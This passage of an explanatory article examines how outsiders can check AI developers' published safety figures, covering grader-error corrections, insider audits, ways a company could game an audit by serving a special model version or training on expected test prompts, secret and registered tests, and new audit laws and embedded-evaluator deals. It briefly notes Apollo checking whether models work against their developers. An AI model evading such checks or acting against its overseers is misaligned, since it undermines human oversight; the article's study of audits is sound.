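0.75 × 400 + 0.02 × 9,600 = 492

The corrected rate is 4.9%, with a margin of about 1.9 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the passes, because each missed failure in the sample represents 48 in the full set. Reviewers with a bigger budget should therefore read more passes. This method is a practical version of correcting a rate for the grader's errors, and it has the same weakness when experts disagree about what counts as harm.

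With the full set of responses and the original labels, an outsider can also recompute the rate under other definitions, such as counting partial help as a failure or counting goals instead of attempts. The recalculation takes minutes. Reading the responses costs more, because one expert spending five minutes on each would need about 33 hours to read 400.

The outsider should choose the sample of responses, because the developer could otherwise pick the most favorable ones. Even a random sample covers only the runs the developer discloses. Some responses are too dangerous to publish, but reviewers can read those on the company's premises.

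### What only insiders can see

An auditor inside the company can ask for the logs of every test run, including those left out of the card. This is the only good way to find out whether a published result was the best of ten configurations. The logs could be incomplete, so the auditor should compare them with records of computer use, where a test with thousands of responses shows up.

An auditor can also test several snapshots of the model that developers saved during training, to see when a behaviour changed and whether a score jumped after the team trained on cases similar to those in the test. An auditor with inside access can switch the safeguards off to see how much of a good result comes from the model itself.

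Checking figures with inside access takes a lot of staff time. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, which is equal to two years of work for one person, and it also has other models to test. It would make little sense to use that much staff time to check a refusal rate to the nearest percentage point.

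### How a developer could game an audit

The most direct way to cheat is to show the auditor a special version. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until it was over. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation to a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes rather than by safety, but released a different version. Meta had labelled the submission experimental, but most readers would have assumed that they could download the ranked model.

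An auditor can check whether a company is giving it a special version of a model by sending the same prompts through an official account and through ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the audit. If the model fails on 1% of 200 prompts through the official account and 10% through the ordinary ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more sensitive version of this check, which compares the whole distribution of answers from two sources. They tested 31 commercial services that host Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from the original model's. A host may compress a model to save money, so a difference doesn't imply deceit.

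The comparison fails if the company recognises the prompts instead of the account. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot and colleagues study the general problem, assuming that a company may change its model as long as the answers it has already given the auditor stay the same. If the model is simple, those fixed answers limit how it can answer other questions, so an auditor can choose revealing questions. A model flexible enough to fit any data can give fair answers to every question the auditor asked and unfair ones to the rest. Godinot and colleagues prove that no way of choosing questions audits such a model better than picking them at random.

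The proof covers fairness measures for systems that classify people or items, so it applies to chatbot refusals only by analogy, but large language models are among the most flexible models. The result suggests that a clever question list can't replace keeping the questions secret and making them look like ordinary use.

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers may also catch a company that alters its answers to look fair, because some of the altered answers will be wrong. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), by Bourrée and colleagues, works out how much unfairness a company can hide before these errors expose it. It also shows that the auditor's knowledge mustn't come from a public dataset, because the company could adjust its answers to match the same data.

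A company that knows roughly what an auditor will ask can pass the audit without detecting the auditor. It can train its model on similar requests, perhaps sincerely believing that this makes the model safer, and pass even if the model does worse on other kinds of requests. An auditor who reuses last year's prompts makes this easy, because the company's servers have already received them.

### Secret tests, registered tests and pinned versions

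Keeping a test set secret helps prevent developers from tuning their models to it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the prompts. Readers can dispute whether models should refuse RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, for example, only because those prompts are public. The holder of a secret set can compromise by publishing a random sample and releasing the rest when it retires the test. The holder also has to keep writing new prompts and get the developer to agree not to store the ones it receives.

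Advance registration protects against selective reporting. Before seeing any results, the developer records which tests it will run, on which model version, with which grader and comparators, and which result will be the main one. Medicine has done this for two decades. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before registration became standard in 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

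The main drawback of registration for AI developers is lost flexibility. A team may discover a week before release that a test is broken, or that the model has a weakness nobody thought to test. Registration needn't prevent the team from fixing or adding tests, as long as it labels the changes. A company that doesn't want to reveal its plans can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't disclose the contents but changes if anyone alters them. When the company later releases the file, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that it is the original.

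Version pinning means keeping the exact tested system, including the model, system prompt and safeguards, available under a fixed name. Otherwise an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or changed the product. Keeping old models running ties up expensive chips, and a pinned system still has every vulnerability that the company has since fixed. A company could limit both problems by keeping the old system only for auditors and only for a fixed period, such as a year.

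### Standards for what to report

Most disputes over the conditions behind a figure would be shorter if system cards had to state those conditions. The best-developed proposal is STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard developed with input from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It includes a three-page template and examples of good reporting. A standard like this makes omissions obvious, but a developer can fill in every field and still have chosen a poor test.

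The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that wants outside audits to become routine. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. It develops standards for audits but doesn't sell audits. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI assurance levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they would have to be able to detect active deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The levels would at least prevent a company from presenting a brief review as a full investigation.

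Government institutes have focused on running their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so others can repeat a test with the same code. METR has moved from testing models towards examining companies. It worked with the research group Redwood to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026 it proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish without delay and tell readers what they were not allowed to see.

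### What the law requires

Illinois has the first American law that makes developers of the most capable models hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it applies to companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit requirement distinguishes this law from the California and New York laws, which also make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California added two laws in September that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

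| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audit? | Yes, every year | No | No yearly audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | Registry in 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from January 1, 2029 | Commission's powers from August 2, 2026 |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer | The company that wants an audit | The Commission |
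| Subject | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework | Internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Compliance with the Act, and risks at European level |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

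The Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company must give its auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require them to read the materials on its premises and may restrict their notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

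An Illinois audit could still leave a bad safety figure uncorrected. The auditor checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, so a company that promised to run a certain refusal test, and ran it, has complied even if the test measures very little. The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a misleading refusal rate for questions about drugs or self-harm would fall outside that ban. Reasonable statements made in good faith are also exempt. A small provision that requires developers to publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that people can check claims more easily, may be more useful to outsiders.

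TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. TechNet has a point, because an accountant can check a balance sheet against detailed rules that the whole profession shares, and no comparable rules exist for judging whether a jailbreak test was good enough.

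California's AB 1405 bars AI auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and requires them to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. It also excludes anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. The registration rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a researcher who repeats a refusal test from home probably wouldn't need to register. Under SB 813, auditors can also apply for a state credential. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies some reason to get one.

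The Business Software Alliance opposed both California bills because they add state-specific rules while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the bills. Governor Gavin Newsom then sped up the timetable and asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026 on placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies.

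The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through its interface or to its source code. The company can't choose the examiner, and it risks a fine if it refuses access. But the Commission needs a reason to start an evaluation, so most published figures will never be checked this way.

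### What the companies have agreed to

In September 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to independent external auditors. The accord doesn't settle what the auditors can see or publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

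Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

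OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of evaluators, but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

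That rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it weakens one of the main reasons for being on site. Employees know which tests the team dropped and why, but this is often hard to prove from documents. They may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

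Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since details of a successful jailbreak help attackers and details of training help competitors. But a redaction can also remove evidence that readers need to judge a conclusion. The right to complain publicly about redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that something important is missing, even if they can't find out what.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

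Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison leaves out the important fact that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

Evaluators also have a conflict of interest when the company they assess pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to work as an evaluator, and that the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove the conflict but limit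 the work to what donors will support.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements to check the auditors' work. Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. The new system greatly reduced the number of plants falsely reported as within the limit, and plants under it then polluted less.

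The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a language model. But AI companies could pay into a similar fund without showing auditors any more secrets than they do now. Random assignment would be harder to arrange, because it needs a pool of qualified auditors, and in October 2026 METR was the only organisation with Anthropic's highest level of access.
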